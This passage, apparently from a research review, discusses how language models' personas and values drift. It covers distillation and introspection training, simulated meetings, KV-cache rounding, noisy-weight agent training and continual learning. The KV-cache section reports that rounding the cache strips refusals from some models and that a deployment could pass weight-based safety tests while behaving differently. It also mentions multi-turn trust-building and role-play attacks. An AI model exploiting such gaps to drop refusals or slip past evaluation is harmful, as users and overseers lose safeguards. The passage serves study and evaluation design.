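To test the result, the researchers had the original model write the first reply to a user in its usual assistant voice. The user then said "Tell me more", and the fine-tuned model wrote the second reply. The first reply should pull the fine-tuned model back towards the default assistant. A classifier then guessed which of the eleven characters had written the second reply. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

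| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Like the takeover tests for agents, this experiment shows how much existing drift carries over. Introspection clearly helped, but the reason is uncertain because it added both more training and a new kind of data, including some long conversations. The fully trained models also stayed in character better in single replies when users told them to stop role-playing, so part of their advantage on the second turn may come from a stronger character in general rather than a specific resistance to earlier text. Recovering from one reply is also much easier than holding a character for fifty turns.

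Maiya and colleagues also used Elo scores to measure how strongly each model preferred to express one trait over another, across about 150 traits. The scores were more spread out after training, so the models had firmer preferences. This fits the weak-preference explanation of instability. The effect of fine-tuning on later turns may depend on whether it widens or narrows the margins between preferences. A direct test would be to measure these margins right after training and check whether they predict which answers change later in the conversation.

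In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) ran much longer interactions. They fine-tuned three large models on transcripts of public meetings from an appeals court, a school board and a district council, then had the models simulate new meetings with the same participants. They used a classifier to predict which participant each simulated remark was meant to come from, and measured drift as the change in its accuracy between the first and last tenths of a meeting. The average size of this change was 0.128 for models given only a prompt describing each speaker and 0.080 for the fine-tuned models.

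The improvement is less certain than it looks from those averages. Fine-tuning reduced drift in 12 of 18 matched comparisons, but if it had no effect, a result at least that good would occur by chance about 12% of the time. A second measure covered only whether a remark could plausibly have come from the intended speaker. On that measure, averaged over the three kinds of meeting, drift was larger after fine-tuning in four of six comparisons.

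The fine-tuned models often became more recognizable as a meeting went on, while speakers that relied on a prompt tended to become less so. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that the fine-tuned models improved because later turns look more like their training examples, each of which included some earlier dialogue. If they are right, fine-tuning stabilizes a model most in contexts that resemble its training data, much as emergent misalignment is strongest there.

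The simulations also cut the conversation history to the latest 1,024 tokens, which is well under a thousand words, so the context soon stopped growing even as the number of turns kept rising. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a model behaves with a hundred turns in its context. It also measures whether remarks sound like a particular speaker, and a simulated judge could keep the same style while changing position on every case.

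### Rounding the stored context

Rounding the numbers in a model's key-value cache can disturb the model without changing its weights or the text of the conversation. To avoid repeating calculations, the cache stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token at every layer. The key determines how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value holds the information they take from it (this kind of "value" is unrelated to a model's values). The cache grows with the conversation, so operators often round its numbers to save memory.

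Rounding the cache, like rounding the weights, is a form of compression that adds error to the model's calculations. But the error lasts only as long as the conversation, as the effect of context does, and each new turn adds more numbers to round.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested how rounding the KV cache affects refusal in eleven models. They mainly measured the share of refusals that turned into compliance after rounding. At 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals on a standard set of harmful requests, Mistral-7B lost 15.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8%. Gemma-2-9B lost almost none until 2 bits, when it lost 91.8%.

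The researchers trace these differences to where each model carries its refusal signal. Suppose the software rounds every number in a key to one of the same sixteen values. If the largest number can reach 30, those values are 0, 2, 4 and so on. A number that varies only between 0.1 and 0.9 then always rounds to 0, and the information it carried is lost. With its own scale, that number would have sixteen possible values between 0.1 and 0.9. If refusal depends on small numbers like this one, the model can lose refusals while still writing fluently. Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3% at the setting where it lost 15.2% of its refusals.

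In Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, rounding damaged much more than refusals. At 6 bits, the model's perplexity was already about 1,800 times higher than normal. At 4 bits, the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 69.5% to 16.6%. Damage this broad can hardly be described as a change in the model's priorities.

The measure also counts only lost refusals, not new ones. At 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-72B lost 1.4% of its refusals on another set of 320 requests, but its total refusals rose from 214 to 222. Random flips alone will produce some apparent loss, even if the model becomes more cautious overall.

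Xu and colleagues tested longer contexts by placing 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text, on subjects such as tides and papermaking, before each harmful request. They also ran conversations in which a user built up trust, changed the subject or set up a role-play. The table shows the share of refusals that two models lost with the cache at 4-bit precision.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
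|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 90.3% | 15.2% |
| Harmful request after encyclopedia text | 91–100% | 1.5–13.8% |
| Hostile conversation of several turns | 75% | 0% |

The encyclopedia test comes close to a crossed design, since it varies cache precision and context length and recalculates the unrounded baseline at each length. Longer contexts did not appear to make the damage worse. However, Qwen-2.5-7B had already lost nearly all the refusals it could lose, so only Mistral-7B's results are informative, and each of those is based on about 63 refusals. The test also leaves out the model's own earlier replies, through which errors from the rounded cache could build up.

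The paper says that the conversations "amplify the pattern", but the table does not support this. The gap between the two models is 75 percentage points both with a single request and in conversation, and both models lost a smaller share of their refusals in conversation. Tests this small are also too imprecise to settle the question. With a dozen scenarios, for example, one model might start with eight refusals and lose six, which is 75%, while another might start with six and lose none. The 95% interval for the first model's rate of loss would run from about 41% to 93%, and the second model's true rate could be as high as 39%.

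The most practically important result for the app in the running case comes from vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30 of its 99 refusals under one standard 8-bit cache setting and 7 under a more precise 8-bit setting. A third party could therefore publish the developer's exact weights, pass any test of those weights, and still offer users a model that behaves differently. In simulations at 4 bits, keeping the cache unrounded in the first two of the model's 28 layers cut the loss of refusals from 90.3% to 1.9%. An evaluation should record the cache settings along with the weights version.

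### Agents trained under weight noise

If small errors in the weights make a model less reliable over many steps, training it with such errors might help. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as an agent for two simulated tasks, online shopping and household chores. During training, they multiplied each number inside the feedforward layers by 1 + ξ, where ξ is random noise, which has the same effect as scaling the matching column of the next weight matrix by the same factor.

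On the shopping task, an agent trained with the same amount of noise everywhere did worse than an ordinary one, both with its weights intact and after rounding. The paper's method adds less noise where the agent's performance is most sensitive to it and adjusts the overall amount during training. The table shows how often agents completed the shopping task after different changes to their weights.

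| Change to the trained agent | Ordinary training | Training with adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| Weights rounded to 6 bits | 45.2% | 55.7% |
| 40% of feedforward weights removed | 42.0% | 50.2% |
| 20% of feedforward channels removed | 2.3% | 12.4% |

Training with random noise also helped against rounding and pruning, so at least some robustness carries over from one kind of weight change to another. But at 4 bits, every agent's success rate on the shopping task still fell below 10%.

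The number of steps in a task is clearly not enough to predict how much weight errors will harm an agent. In ordinarily trained agents, rounding the weights to 6 bits cut success from 57.0% to 45.2% on the shopping task, which allows up to 15 steps, but only from 87.6% to 87.0% on the household task, which allows up to 50. Longer tasks might be expected to suffer more, since one bad action can spoil everything that follows. If rounding added a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, an agent would avoid such mistakes 86% of the time over 15 steps and only 61% of the time over 50. However, the two tasks differ in many ways besides length.

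All these figures measure task success, not values. An agent can fail to buy the right product because it wrote a command in the wrong format, or succeed while ignoring a rule about which sellers to avoid. The same experiment could test for goal drift if each task included a constraint that made success harder, such as a spending limit, and the researchers counted violations separately from failures.

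### When a long interaction changes the weights

The cases so far assume that the weights stay fixed during a conversation. In continual learning, a developer keeps training a model after release, possibly on its own conversations. In test-time training, the software adjusts the weights while the model is in use. With either method, drift learned from a conversation can remain after the context is gone.

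The drift equation for turns can also describe a series of conversations. Suppose the model drifts by 0.5 during each conversation, and training on that conversation stores 2% of the drift, or 0.01, in the weights. After a hundred conversations, the model would start each new one 1.0 away from its original values, twice as far as any single conversation moved it. If something also removed 5% of the stored drift after each conversation, the stored drift would level off at 0.2.

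*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes a training objective that could provide this correction. In simplified notation, the developer minimizes

loss = L + λR − γM.

Here L is low when the model satisfies current preferences, R is a penalty for moving away from earlier aligned versions, and M is an optional term for remembering past preferences. λ and γ set how much R and M count. R is similar to the KL penalty in fine-tuning.

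A large λ would preserve flaws in the earlier versions as well as good values. *Beyond Static Models* also points out that the target shifts because regulations and norms change and developers discover new failures. The formula does not specify which conversations should change the model, and it is not evidence of how well any real model's values would survive such training.

A developer could measure this by slightly extending the two comparisons. Let W₀ be the weights at release and Wₙ the weights after n conversations. The gap between V(Wₙ, C0) and V(W₀, C0), both measured in a fresh context, is the drift stored in the weights. The gap between V(Wₙ, Ct) and V(Wₙ, C0), measured with the weights temporarily frozen, is the drift the current conversation adds. Repeating the second measurement as n grows would show whether learning from conversations also makes the model's values easier for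 the next conversation to change.
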